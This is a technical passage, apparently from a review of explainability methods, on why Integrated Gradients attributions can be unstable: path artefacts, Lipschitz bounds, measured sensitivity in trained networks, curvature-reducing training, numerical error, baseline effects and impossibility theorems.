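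The simpler quantity can fail to detect the instability in the table. Between (1, 0.9) and (1, 0.8), only x₂ changes and the output barely changes, so the IG scores along that short line are close to zero. With (0, 0) as the baseline, both features' scores change by 5 between the same two inputs. Adversarial training may still make attributions more stable, but the equivalence does not prove that it does so for IG with a fixed baseline.

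### Curved boundaries

The half-moons boundary is curved, but the same reasoning applies approximately if the steep band is thin. Close to the point where a line crosses it, the boundary looks straight. Let n be a vector perpendicular to the boundary at that point. The crossing then contributes roughly

(nᵢΔᵢ / n·Δ) × (change in output at the crossing)

to the score of feature i. This is the earlier formula with n in place of w. If the line crosses several times, the contributions add up.

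Lines to different points in the same crescent can cross the boundary at places where it runs in different directions. Both n and Δ then vary from point to point, although the output changes by nearly the same amount. A line that runs beside the boundary for a long way has a small n·Δ where it crosses, which explains the large cancelling scores in the half-moons plots.

Curvature can also make nearby attributions differ, because one line may clip a steep region that its neighbour misses. Suppose the output is 1 inside a disc and 0 outside, with a thin steep band at the edge, and a line in the direction (1, 1) passes just inside the edge. The line enters and leaves at the same angle φ to the edge. The output rises by 1 on entry and falls by 1 on exit, so the scores sum to zero. But the gradient's component perpendicular to the line points the same way at both crossings, so its contributions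 add instead of cancelling, and the scores are (cot φ, −cot φ) or the reverse.

If the line reaches a depth of only 0.5% of the disc's radius, φ is about 5.7 degrees and the scores are about (10, −10), as long as the steep band is much thinner than that depth. A neighbouring line that misses the disc gives (0, 0). Both inputs lie outside the disc and have an output of 0, and examining the model near either input would not reveal the difference.

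### Jumps in networks with ReLU or max units

In the sigmoid example, the scores change quickly but continuously. ReLU and max units can make them jump, because the function has creases where these units switch, and its gradient jumps there.

Take F = max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0). On the line to (1, 0.99), x₁ is larger than x₂ everywhere after the baseline, so the partial derivatives are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the attributions are (1, 0). On the line to (0.99, 1), x₂ is always larger after the baseline, and the attributions are (0, 1). F equals 1 at both inputs, which are only about 0.014 apart. Replacing 0.99 with 0.9999 moves them a hundred times closer together without changing either set of attributions.

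The example violates both stability axioms that Sarpong and Commey list. Lipschitz stability fails because the distance between the inputs can shrink to zero while the difference in scores stays the same, and the weaker axiom of continuity fails because the scores jump.

The jump occurs because the crease x₁ = x₂ passes through the baseline, so a tiny change in the input moves the whole line from one side of the crease to the other. If the baseline is (0, 0.1) instead, lines to inputs near (1, 1) start on one side and may cross the crease partway. The score of x₁ is 0.5 for the input (1, 0.9), 0.09 for (1, 0.99) and 0 for (1, 1). The score falls continuously, but near (1, 1) it changes ten times as fast as the input. For a baseline at (0, c), this factor is 1/c, so the change becomes more abrupt as the baseline approaches the crease.

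Every crease has this effect in a ReLU network without bias terms, which are constants added inside the layers. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The gradient is therefore constant along any line from a zero baseline, and IGᵢ is xᵢ times the partial derivative at the input. The scores jump wherever that derivative jumps, unless xᵢ is zero. Most trained networks have bias terms, which shift the creases away from the zero input.

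### A limit on how fast the scores can change

Lundstrom and colleagues reasoned that IG should be more sensitive to its input when the model is more sensitive, and proved a two-part theorem. The first part is the negative result for ReLU and max units already mentioned. Their counterexample is similar to the one above, with F = max(x₂ − x₁, x₁ − x₂), the absolute difference between the features. The inputs (1, 1 + ε/2) and (1, 1 − ε/2) both give an output of ε/2, but x₁'s scores differ by 2 however small ε is.

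The second part gives a guarantee for smoother models. Suppose that:

- the gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, so the gradients at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points;
- the partial derivative with respect to feature i never exceeds M in absolute value;
- feature i can vary over a range of width Rᵢ, such as 1 for a pixel with values from 0 to 1.

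Then, for a fixed baseline, the score of feature i is Lipschitz continuous in the input with a constant of at most

M + ½RᵢL

To prove this, take a second input y near x. Let p(t) and q(t) be the points at fraction t along the lines from b to x and from b to y. Write P for the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the first line and Q for its average along the second. The difference between the scores is

(xᵢ − bᵢ)P − (yᵢ − bᵢ)Q = (xᵢ − yᵢ)P + (yᵢ − bᵢ)(P − Q)

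The first term on the right is at most M‖x − y‖, because P is an average of derivatives no larger than M.

For the second term, p(t) − q(t) = t(x − y), so the derivatives at p(t) and q(t) differ by at most Lt‖x − y‖. The average of t from 0 to 1 is ½, so P and Q differ by at most ½L‖x − y‖. Since |yᵢ − bᵢ| is at most Rᵢ, the second term is at most ½RᵢL‖x − y‖. Adding the two bounds completes the proof.

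The M term covers the change in feature i's distance from its baseline value. If the pixel becomes slightly brighter, the average derivative is multiplied by a slightly larger distance. The L term covers the change in the gradients along the line, which can happen even if feature i stays the same. In the sigmoid example, x₁ is 1 in both inputs, so the entire change in its score comes from the L term. The factor of ½ arises because the two lines start at the same baseline and separate steadily, so their average separation is half the distance between the inputs.

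### Why a steep boundary weakens the guarantee

Making a boundary steeper increases L faster than M. In the sigmoid example, where the slope parameter k was 200, the largest partial derivative is k/4 and the Lipschitz constant of the gradient is about 0.19k², so doubling k doubles M and quadruples L.

The next table compares three slopes, with features that range from 0 to 1. The last column is the largest change in x₁'s score that the theorem allows between two inputs 0.1 apart.

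| Slope k | Scores at (1, 0.9) | Scores at (1, 0.8) | M | L | Actual change in x₁'s score | Change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.50, −0.45) | (0.50, −0.40) | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| 20 | (4.62, −4.16) | (3.42, −2.73) | 5 | 77 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 200 | (10.00, −9.00) | (5.00, −4.00) | 50 | 7,698 | 5.0 | 390 |

With a slope of 2, the theorem guarantees that the two attributions are similar. With a slope of 200, it allows a change of 390, which is uninformative because x₁'s score in this model always lies between 0 and 50.

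The theorem's limit of 3,899 applies to every pair of inputs in the box, including those on the boundary, where the output also changes quickly. There, x₁'s score can change by about 1,200 per unit of distance, roughly a third of the limit. The limit is therefore fairly close to the worst case, but too loose to be very informative about inputs in the flat region. The limit is also the same whether or not the two outputs are equal, although a difference in attributions is most puzzling when they are.

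For a ReLU network with creases, the gradient jumps and no finite L exists, so the second part of the theorem does not apply. Smoothing the creases makes the theorem applicable without necessarily making the attributions stable. The function

0.001 log(exp(1000x₁) + exp(1000x₂))

is a smooth approximation to max(x₁, x₂), with M = 1 and L = 500. From the baseline (0, 0), x₁'s score is still about 0.93 for the input (1, 0.99) and 0.07 for (0.99, 1). The jump has become a steep ramp. Networks built from smooth activation functions can have the same problem if they contain sharp bends.

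*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) gives a local version of the guarantee, in which IG is locally Lipschitz at an input if the model's gradient is locally Lipschitz. This condition has to hold around the whole path, not just near the input. Let h be the smooth bump from the earlier worked example, which is zero unless the feature average s is between 0.6 and 0.7, and let F = h(s)|x₁ − x₂|. Near (1, 1), F is zero and smooth, but lines from (0, 0) to that area pass through the bump, where F has a crease. The scores are about (1, −1) for the input (1, 0.99) and (−1, 1) for (0.99, 1), although both outputs are exactly 0.

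Even when L is finite, it is hard to calculate for a real network. Myana and colleagues derived a limit of the same form for one part of the change in their own method's attributions, with the path length in place of Rᵢ. They noted that the Lipschitz constants of a deep network and its gradient are generally intractable, and chose their method's main setting by experiment instead of calculating it from the theorem. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that earlier researchers also studied the local sensitivity of attributions by experiment, either sampling random points around an input or searching nearby examples in a dataset.

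## How unstable the attributions of trained networks are

The steep regions in the earlier examples were easy to find because the models had only two features and could be plotted. A photograph classifier has too many features to plot, so researchers change the input slightly, recompute the attributions and measure the difference.

### Two measures of stability

Let A(x) be the vector of attributions for the input x. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the attributions within a small neighbourhood of the input:

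max ‖A(y) − A(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Max-sensitivity measures absolute change, so a method with larger attribution scores would look less stable. Yeh and colleagues therefore scaled every attribution vector to length 1 before measuring the change. Max-sensitivity is then 0 if the attributions never change, about 1.41 if they become perpendicular to the original ones, and at most 2. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses max-sensitivity alongside the average change, because one large deviation can matter even when the average looks acceptable.

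Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the attributions by the distance between the inputs:

max ‖A(y) − A(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖

This estimates a local Lipschitz constant. In one version, y can be any point in a small ball around x. In the other, y must be another test example within the same distance. The second version suits categorical data, where a slight continuous change to a feature has no meaning.

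All of these estimates are lower bounds on the worst case, because a larger change could exist at an untested point. Yeh and colleagues tried 50 random points around each image, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran an automated search limited to 200 evaluations. The test-set version compares only real examples, which makes its findings realistic, but it misses the points between them and has nothing to compare if no other example is close enough.

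Scaling the attributions to a length of 1 also hides changes in their size. In the earlier sigmoid example, the inputs (1, 0.9) and (1, 0.8) had attributions of about (10, −9) and (5, −4). After scaling, these vectors differ by only 0.06, because they point in nearly the same direction. Miglani and colleagues instead divided the change by the length of the original attributions, which gives 0.53 here. The halving of the scores matters to someone who reads them as amounts, but not to someone who only wants to know which features rank highest.

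The Lipschitz estimate is unreliable where attributions jump. For F = max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0), the estimate is at least 100 if the search finds the pair (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), and at least 10,000 if it finds (1, 0.9999) and (0.9999, 1). The true value is infinite, so the estimate mostly reflects how close together the tested points were. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the scores do.

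Neither measure requires the two outputs to be equal, so a high value can also result from a change in the model's output. A low value doesn't prove that the attributions are good, because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, a method that returned the same attributions for every input would have a max-sensitivity of zero.

### Sensitivity under random changes

Yeh and colleagues measured max-sensitivity on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by up to 0.1. They multiplied the gradient by the input to make it comparable with IG, which also multiplies by the input when the baseline is zero. The table gives averages over 50 images.

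| Dataset | Gradient times input | IG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.93 |

IG was more stable than the gradient on all three datasets, though only slightly on CIFAR-10, but its attributions still changed a lot. A distance of 0.93 between two vectors of length 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.57, and a distance of 1.08 to about 0.42. So for a typical photograph, at least one of 50 random changes produced attributions that only loosely resembled the originals.

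Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reached a similar conclusion using their Lipschitz estimate on 100 MNIST digits. Small changes to the input altered the attributions of every method they tested, including IG. The least stable were black-box methods, which query the model with altered inputs. One example is LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for inputs near the one being explained.

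### Random and chosen perturbations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed early on, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, that attributions can change while the prediction stays the same. Their main experiment used SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network, and 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They compared plain gradients, IG with 100 steps, and DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the network according to how much each unit's activation differs from its value at a reference input. For each method, they took the absolute values of the scores and scaled them to sum to 1.

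Ghorbani and colleagues first moved every pixel value up or down at random by 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For each of the three methods, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, two unrelated sets of 1,000 would share about 2%, so the maps still had something in common. They also note that the random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mainly disturbed local patches. A person comparing two of these maps by eye would probably see less difference than they would expect from the overlap figure.

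Perturbations chosen to alter the map had a far larger effect with the same limit on each pixel. In one photograph of a trailer truck, such a perturbation moved the focus of all three maps from the truck to a cloud above it. In these experiments, the predicted label never changed and the network's confidence did not change significantly.

IG was the hardest of the three methods to shift, whether measured by the overlap in top pixels, the correlation between rankings or the displacement of the map's centre. The same was true on CIFAR-10 with a different network. Averaging gradients along a path seems to give some protection compared with taking one gradient at the input, but not enough to make the map dependable when somebody has a motive to alter it.

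A calculation by Ghorbani and colleagues suggests why chosen perturbations do so much more than random ones. Take the model F = g(w·x) again. A small perturbation δ changes each entry of the gradient by a fraction of roughly

(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

For an image with 150,528 features, all with weights of equal size and changes of equal size, w·δ is about 388 times larger when every change matches the sign of its weight than it typically is when the signs are random. The largest of 50 random draws would reach less than 1% of that worst case, so a sampled max-sensitivity gives little assurance about deliberately chosen perturbations.

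This single-layer model only partly explains the experiments. Every entry of its gradient changes by the same fraction, so the ranking of the pixels in a gradient map would stay the same, as would the scaled scores. Reordering the pixels requires the gradient to change direction, which only happens in a more complicated network. The model also cannot separate the explanation from the prediction, because the perturbation that most affects its gradient is also the one that most affects its output. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that these two perturbations can be perpendicular in deeper networks.

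They also argued that inputs with more features are more fragile, and found that maps were more stable on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. But they used a different network for each dataset, and Yeh and colleagues found IG less stable on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Evidently, factors other than the number of features also matter.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, tried to make an image's attribution map match that of a different image while keeping all the class probabilities nearly constant. This is harder than just disrupting the map. They used VGG-16 and 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six attribution methods, including IG with a baseline of zero and 30 steps. In one example, they made the map for a photograph of a dog closely resemble the map for a photograph of a cat.

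All the altered photographs kept their original class, and the median change in the probability vector was about 0.001, so a drop in the model's certainty does not explain why the maps changed. Dombrowski and colleagues obtained comparable results on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, but they used plain gradients for those networks. Their evidence about IG therefore comes from VGG-16.

### Curvature

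A plain gradient map shows the model's gradient at an input, so how much it changes between nearby inputs depends on the model's curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. The Hessian, a table of all the second derivatives, describes this curvature. Its entry for features i and j is the rate at which the slope in feature i changes as feature j changes. In a linear model every entry is zero, so the gradient is the same everywhere.

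Dombrowski and colleagues studied the curvature of a level surface, which is a set of inputs that all give the same output. The gradient is always perpendicular to this surface, so its direction turns as the surface bends. With two features, the surface is a curve. If the curve bends through a right angle with a radius of 0.01, moving about 0.016 along it turns the gradient by 90 degrees without changing the output.

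Their theorem turns this picture into a bound. Let n(x) be the gradient scaled to a length of 1. For two nearby inputs p and q on the same level surface,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| d(p, q) ≤ βC d(p, q)

Here λ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest route from p to q along the surface. The constant C depends on the network's weights. The last quantity, β, comes from softplus, a smooth replacement for ReLU:

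softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

The larger β is, the sharper the bend and the closer it is to a ReLU's. The theorem allows two very similar images to have very different gradients if the surface bends sharply, or if it is so folded that the route along it between the images is much longer than the straight line.

The theorem also assumes that the gradient's length stays above some minimum. This matters because the curvature of a level surface is the relevant part of the Hessian divided by the gradient's length. Where the model is nearly flat in every direction, a tiny change in the gradient can greatly change its direction.

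None of this applies directly to IG. The theorem compares single gradients, scaled to length 1, at inputs with equal outputs. IG averages unscaled gradients along whole lines, and points at the same fraction of the way along two lines can have different outputs.

A later result comes closer. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, drop the requirement of equal outputs. If the size of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds H, then

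‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ H × (length of any route from x to y)

This too is about plain gradients. But it means that H is a Lipschitz constant for the gradient, so H can serve as L in the bound that Lundstrom and colleagues proved for IG.

### Training networks with less curvature

For a fully connected softplus network, the 2020 paper also bounds the Hessian in terms of the weights. Let wₗ be the size of layer l's weight matrix, measured in the same way as the Hessian. With three layers, the bound is

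(β/4) (w₁²w₂w₃ + w₁²w₂²w₃ + w₁²w₂²w₃²)

If β is 10 and every layer has size 2, the formula gives 280. Reducing every layer to size 1 lowers this to 7.5, while halving β only halves it. Dombrowski and colleagues derived two changes to training from the formula: weight decay, which penalises large weights, and softplus with a small β. Their third change penalises the size of the Hessian directly, using random vectors to estimate it with little computation.

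The value of β alone doesn't determine how smooth a softplus network is, because rescaling the weights can produce a network with a different β and exactly the same outputs. Dombrowski and colleagues checked the weights of networks trained from scratch with different values of β and found them similar in size, so the smaller β did give a smoother function.

The formula fails for ReLU networks because β is effectively infinite. The replacement bound adds up a contribution from every crease along a path of constant output. Each contribution depends only on the weights, so weight decay has a theoretical justification for ReLU networks too.

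They tested the three changes on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range to each of the 10,000 test images, then correlated each noisy image's map with the original image's map. The table gives some of their results for plain gradients.

| Weight decay | Activation | Hessian penalty | Test accuracy | Correlation of gradient maps |
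|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ReLU | None | 85.75% | 0.32 |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | None | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | ReLU | None | 86.10% | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | ReLU | None | 81.41% | 0.64 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | None | 88.84% | 0.49 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 1 | None | 86.80% | 0.63 |
| None | Softplus, β = 10 | None | 85.61% | 0.34 |
| None | Softplus, β = 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 85.74% | 0.73 |
| None | Softplus, β = 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 84.12% | 0.90 |

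The Hessian penalty had the largest effect. At 10⁻⁶ it raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.73 with no loss of accuracy, and the measured size of the Hessian fell from 504 to 21. Weight decay and a smaller β also raised the correlation, but using either one to raise it above 0.6 lost some of the accuracy that moderate weight decay had gained.

Dombrowski and colleagues compared the original network with one that combined all three changes. The correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for IG and from 0.32 to 0.73 for plain gradients. The plain-gradient correlation is no higher than the Hessian penalty achieved without weight decay, so weight decay may mainly improve the combined network's accuracy. They report that each change helped with every attribution method they considered.

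The improvement in IG was not guaranteed, because the penalty acts on the Hessian at the training images, while most of an IG path runs through faded versions of an image that the network never saw in training. Evidently some of the smoothing carries over to the path, at least in this small network. But the noise was random, so the result does not show how well IG in the new network would withstand deliberately chosen perturbations. The noise also lowered accuracy a little, so a few of the maps changed along with the model's answer.

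Retraining is not always possible. In their 2019 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues kept the trained model and replaced ReLU with softplus only while computing the map. With β around 1, this largely recovered the original maps from the manipulated images for all six methods, much as averaging over noisy inputs does, but with less computation. However, the resulting map describes a smoothed copy of the network, which may process the image slightly differently from the network in use.

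Adversarial training is another way to reduce curvature. For two-class classifiers, Yeh and colleagues proved that the loss on adversarially altered inputs is at most the ordinary loss plus a term for the size of the gradient and a term for the size of the Hessian. They take this as a reason to expect smoother gradients from adversarial training. The inequality is only suggestive, though, because lowering the adversarial loss does not force its upper bound down.

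Their experiment supports the idea. On MNIST, IG's max-sensitivity was 2.05 for an ordinary network and 0.16 for an adversarially trained one. A value of 2.05 is impossible for attribution vectors of length 1, so the scaling must have differed from that in their main comparison. If they left the scores unscaled, part of the drop could reflect smaller scores in the adversarially trained network.

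## Telling a path artefact from other errors and from the model's own behaviour

The experiments on trained networks measured how much attributions change but did not isolate the cause. A surprising score can come from the path, a rough approximation of the integral, the choice of baseline, or the model itself, and using a different path addresses only the first of these.

### Numerical error

Software usually approximates the IG integral with a left sum, which treats the gradient at the start of each step as constant until the next step. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error. If q(t) is the function under the integral, each step adds at most about

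½ |q′(t)| × (step length)²

The error is therefore largest where the gradient changes quickly. The bound relies on a smooth approximation within each step, so it doesn't cover a steep stretch that fits between two sample points.

The earlier worked example has such a stretch. Its exact scores are (5.5, −4.5), because the bump h between 0.6 and 0.7 adds 5 to one score and subtracts 5 from the other. A left sum with ten steps samples the line at 0, 0.1, …, 0.9, and h is zero at all of these points. If the output rises with slope g′(s) = 2 − 2cos(4πs) up to s = 0.5 and is flat afterwards, the ten-step scores are exactly (0.5, 0.5). A more accurate sum would reveal the path artefact that numerical error hides here.

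Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to compute IG exactly for ReLU networks. Their algorithm works through the layers and finds every point on the line from the baseline to the input where a unit switches on or off. The gradient is constant between these points, so the integral is a finite sum of each segment's gradient times its length.

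They compared exact and approximate scores on the CIFAR-10 test images, using three convolutional networks and a black baseline. First they used a number of steps at which the approximate scores roughly summed to the correct total, as the original IG paper recommends. Then they counted the steps needed to bring the error within 5% and keep it there for the next five step counts. Requiring the error to stay within 5% excluded step counts that were accurate only by chance. For example, five steps might be very accurate but four or six very inaccurate.

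| Measurement by Sotoudeh and Thakur | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error when the total is roughly right | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Steps for 5% error, left sum | 137 | 150 | 269 |
| Steps for 5% error, trapezoidal rule | 92 | 92 | 223 |
| Gradients needed for the exact integral | 2,583 | 3,579 | 14,065 |

The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, usually needed fewer steps than the left sum, though it was less accurate on some images. The step counts exclude images that needed more than 1,000 steps. For these small networks, a few hundred steps are enough for most images.

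Larger models may need more points. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies IG to a measure of uncertainty in a language model, used 512 points for each of 123 reference prompts and 2,048 for each of the other five. Another option is to place more points where the gradient changes fastest, but *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) found that its own scheme for doing this made little difference to ordinary IG.

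### What the completeness check can detect

The usual check on the number of steps is to compare the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(b). *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the two equals the numerical error in the integral. But the proof first sums over all the features, so the result applies to the integral of the directional derivative, not to any individual score.

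A large gap shows that the sum is inaccurate, but the scores can also be wrong when the gap is small, because their errors can cancel. The remainder r (the part of the gradient perpendicular to the path) produces path artefacts, and its contributions sum to zero at every sample point, so the check can't detect errors in how the sum approximates them. The ten-step sum above has no gap, although each score is wrong by 5.

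Path artefacts remain even with exact integration. *IDGI* similarly distinguishes the inaccuracy of the sum from the noise it tries to remove from each step.

### Baseline effects

Because IG multiplies by Δᵢ, a pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline scores zero, however strongly the model depends on it. Salek and Enguehard used IG with a black baseline to explain the output of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, on a photograph of black jets. The IG map marked the jets as unimportant and had artefacts just outside their outlines, even though the jets were the objects to classify.

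The baseline matters at least as much as the straight path, which Salek and Enguehard blame. If the baseline is black, a black pixel in the input stays black along any path where no feature reverses direction, so it scores zero. It can get a nonzero score only if the path brightens it and then darkens it again.

Two baselines can give a pixel different scores that are both correct. For example, the model F = 1 − x₁ responds to darkness. A black pixel with x₁ = 0 scores 0 with a black baseline and (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 with a white one, because it adds nothing to the output compared with a black pixel and adds 1 compared with a white pixel. Similarly, a white baseline gives the pixels of a white object a score of 0, even if the model responds to their whiteness.

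The line from the baseline to the input can also stay in a region where the whole gradient is zero. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, illustrate this with F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), the baseline (−1, −1) and the input (0, 0). The sum inside the ReLU only rises from −4 to −2, so both scores are zero, even though raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1.

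By completeness, all the scores can be zero only if the output is the same at both ends of the path. The output is the same in this example, so the zeros are correct. They mislead only a reader who takes them to mean that the features cannot affect the output. Pramanik and colleagues argue that language models contain similar nearly flat regions, which could make IG underestimate the importance of some tokens, but they support this with reasoning rather than measurements of gradients along IG paths. Image classifiers have the opposite problem, because their gradients stay large on saturated stretches of the path.

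### Whether nearby inputs should have similar attributions

Calling attribution instability an error assumes that nearby inputs with equal outputs should have similar attributions. Salek and Enguehard defend this assumption in flat regions, arguing that once a classifier is confident, small changes to the input barely affect its output and so should barely affect the explanation. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) describes another argument, based on fairness, that similar people should receive similar advice on how to change a model's decision.

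The assumption fails when the model depends on different features at the two inputs. For max(x₁, x₂), the IG scores jump between (1, 0) and (0, 1) at x₁ = x₂, but so does the gradient at the input, because only the larger feature affects the output locally. The Shapley value is more stable, changing only from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505) between the inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but it does not show which feature determines the output at each input.

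IG also compares the input with a distant baseline, so it can legitimately give different attributions to inputs in the same flat region. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with either a high income or large savings. Two applicants may be equally certain of approval for different reasons, and every applicant between them may be just as certain. The attributions then have to change somewhere between the two, even if the model's output doesn't.

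Neither argument justifies the change in the sigmoid example, where x₁'s score halved between two nearby inputs although the model depends on x₁ − x₂ in the same way everywhere. It is reasonable to call that change an error.

Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution method recourse sensitive if, whenever a change of limited size can improve the user's outcome sufficiently, its scores point in a direction that lets the user achieve this. They prove that, under mild conditions on what counts as an improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both continuous and recourse sensitive.

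Their proof sketch uses f(x) = x². Suppose a user wants to raise the output by 0.5 and can move by at most 1. Moving left works if x is at most 0.25, and moving right works if x is at least −0.25. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though both would work.

They also give a counterexample for IG, with f(x) = exp(−x²) and a baseline of 0. The score is f(x) − 1, which is negative on both sides of zero. A user far to the right who wants a lower output should move further right, but the negative score points left. The counterexample depends on reading the score as a direction. Dividing the score by x gives the average slope from the baseline, whose sign identifies the correct direction on both sides. At x = 0 the average slope is zero, so the theorem still applies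 there.

Fokkema and colleagues conclude that useful advice should take priority over continuity when the two conflict, though they still consider unnecessary jumps undesirable. Their theorem justifies a jump where the right advice changes, but not large changes where the advice should stay the same.

### Why there is no ground truth

A model does not in general determine a single correct set of scores, as in the x₁x₂ example, so comparing attributions with correct scores cannot generally settle these disputes. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers instead use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions.

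Localisation tests measure how much of the attribution falls within a region people marked as relevant. They assume the model uses the same evidence as people. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which IG also highlights the leaf. If the classifier uses the leaf, a map confined to the butterfly would score better than IG's map but describe the model less accurately.

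Pramanik and colleagues joined story passages to science passages that answered a question, and had two language models, rather than people, label the relevant words. They subtracted the attribution on the whole story from the attribution on the labelled words. IG scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four language models, so it appeared to favour the irrelevant text. However, the test compares a few labelled words with an entire passage. The reported scores are also hard to interpret. HETA's attributions are non-negative and, by the stated definition, sum to 1, so it could score at most 1, but its reported scores were between 4.25 and 5.10.

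Ablation tests assume that a fall in output reflects the loss of important information, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the output may fall because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. An ablation test that replaces pixels with black also cannot reveal that IG with a black baseline has missed a black object, because replacing black pixels with black changes nothing.

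Synthetic data lets researchers choose the rule that links features to labels, but a trained model may have learned a different rule. *XU-RS* therefore uses its original synthetic dataset to check attribution calculations, not to show that the method recovers meaningful evidence. Hand-written functions, such as the bump example, avoid this problem but do not show how often trained networks behave the same way.

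### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model's output would respond to a small change in one feature, for instance whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of getting a loan. The user sees only the attributions and must choose between two possible behaviours, such as the output rising or falling.

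Attribution scores can fail to distinguish models that respond differently to a small change in the input, even when there is only one feature. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The first model is F(x) = x. The second rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls as 2 − x. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 in both. Increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the first model's output but lowers the second's.

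The main theorem generalises this example. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models with the first behaviour, and q the lowest among all models with the second. Then

p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves p + q = 1, so attributions offer no better guarantee. The theorem assumes that:

- the method is complete, and is linear in the sense that when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function;
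- the baseline includes a value of the feature outside the range of changes that the user cares about;
- the possible models include those with the chosen behaviour within that range and simple straight-line pieces outside it, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent.

Every path attribution method is complete and linear, so the theorem applies whichever path is used. In the one-feature example, all paths give the same score, so the failure it describes is not a path artefact. The theorem also doesn't cover attribution instability.

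The theorem also does not show that IG is uninformative about most models, because p and q describe the worst cases. Nor does it cover methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem, as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, is therefore too broad. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result, about ranking features that are correlated with one another.

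Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case for a simple family of one-feature models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope at the input between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict if the output was sensitive to a feature, and whether it would rise or fall when that feature changed. IG and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random. Two IG baselines gave different results, though both were often near chance.

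These experiments used 20 steps for IG, far fewer than Sotoudeh and Thakur needed for 5% error on their CIFAR-10 networks. Some of IG's poor performance on images may therefore be due to numerical error.

To find out how a small change in a feature affects the output, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and observing the output directly. They prove that enough random queries will detect sensitivity if the model's steepness has a known limit. With a limit of 1 and ten features that can change by 5%, about 20,000 queries detect an output change of more than 1% over 90% of the time. Steeper models and larger sets of features require more queries.

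### An ordered diagnosis

If the question is about the difference from a baseline, the following five checks help identify the source of a suspicious score. The order matters because each check rules out an explanation that could confuse a later one. The bump example, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), illustrates all of them.

1. Refine the steps until the individual scores stop changing over several successive step counts, and don't rely on the total alone. For a small ReLU network, compute the integral exactly. In the example, ten steps miss the bump.

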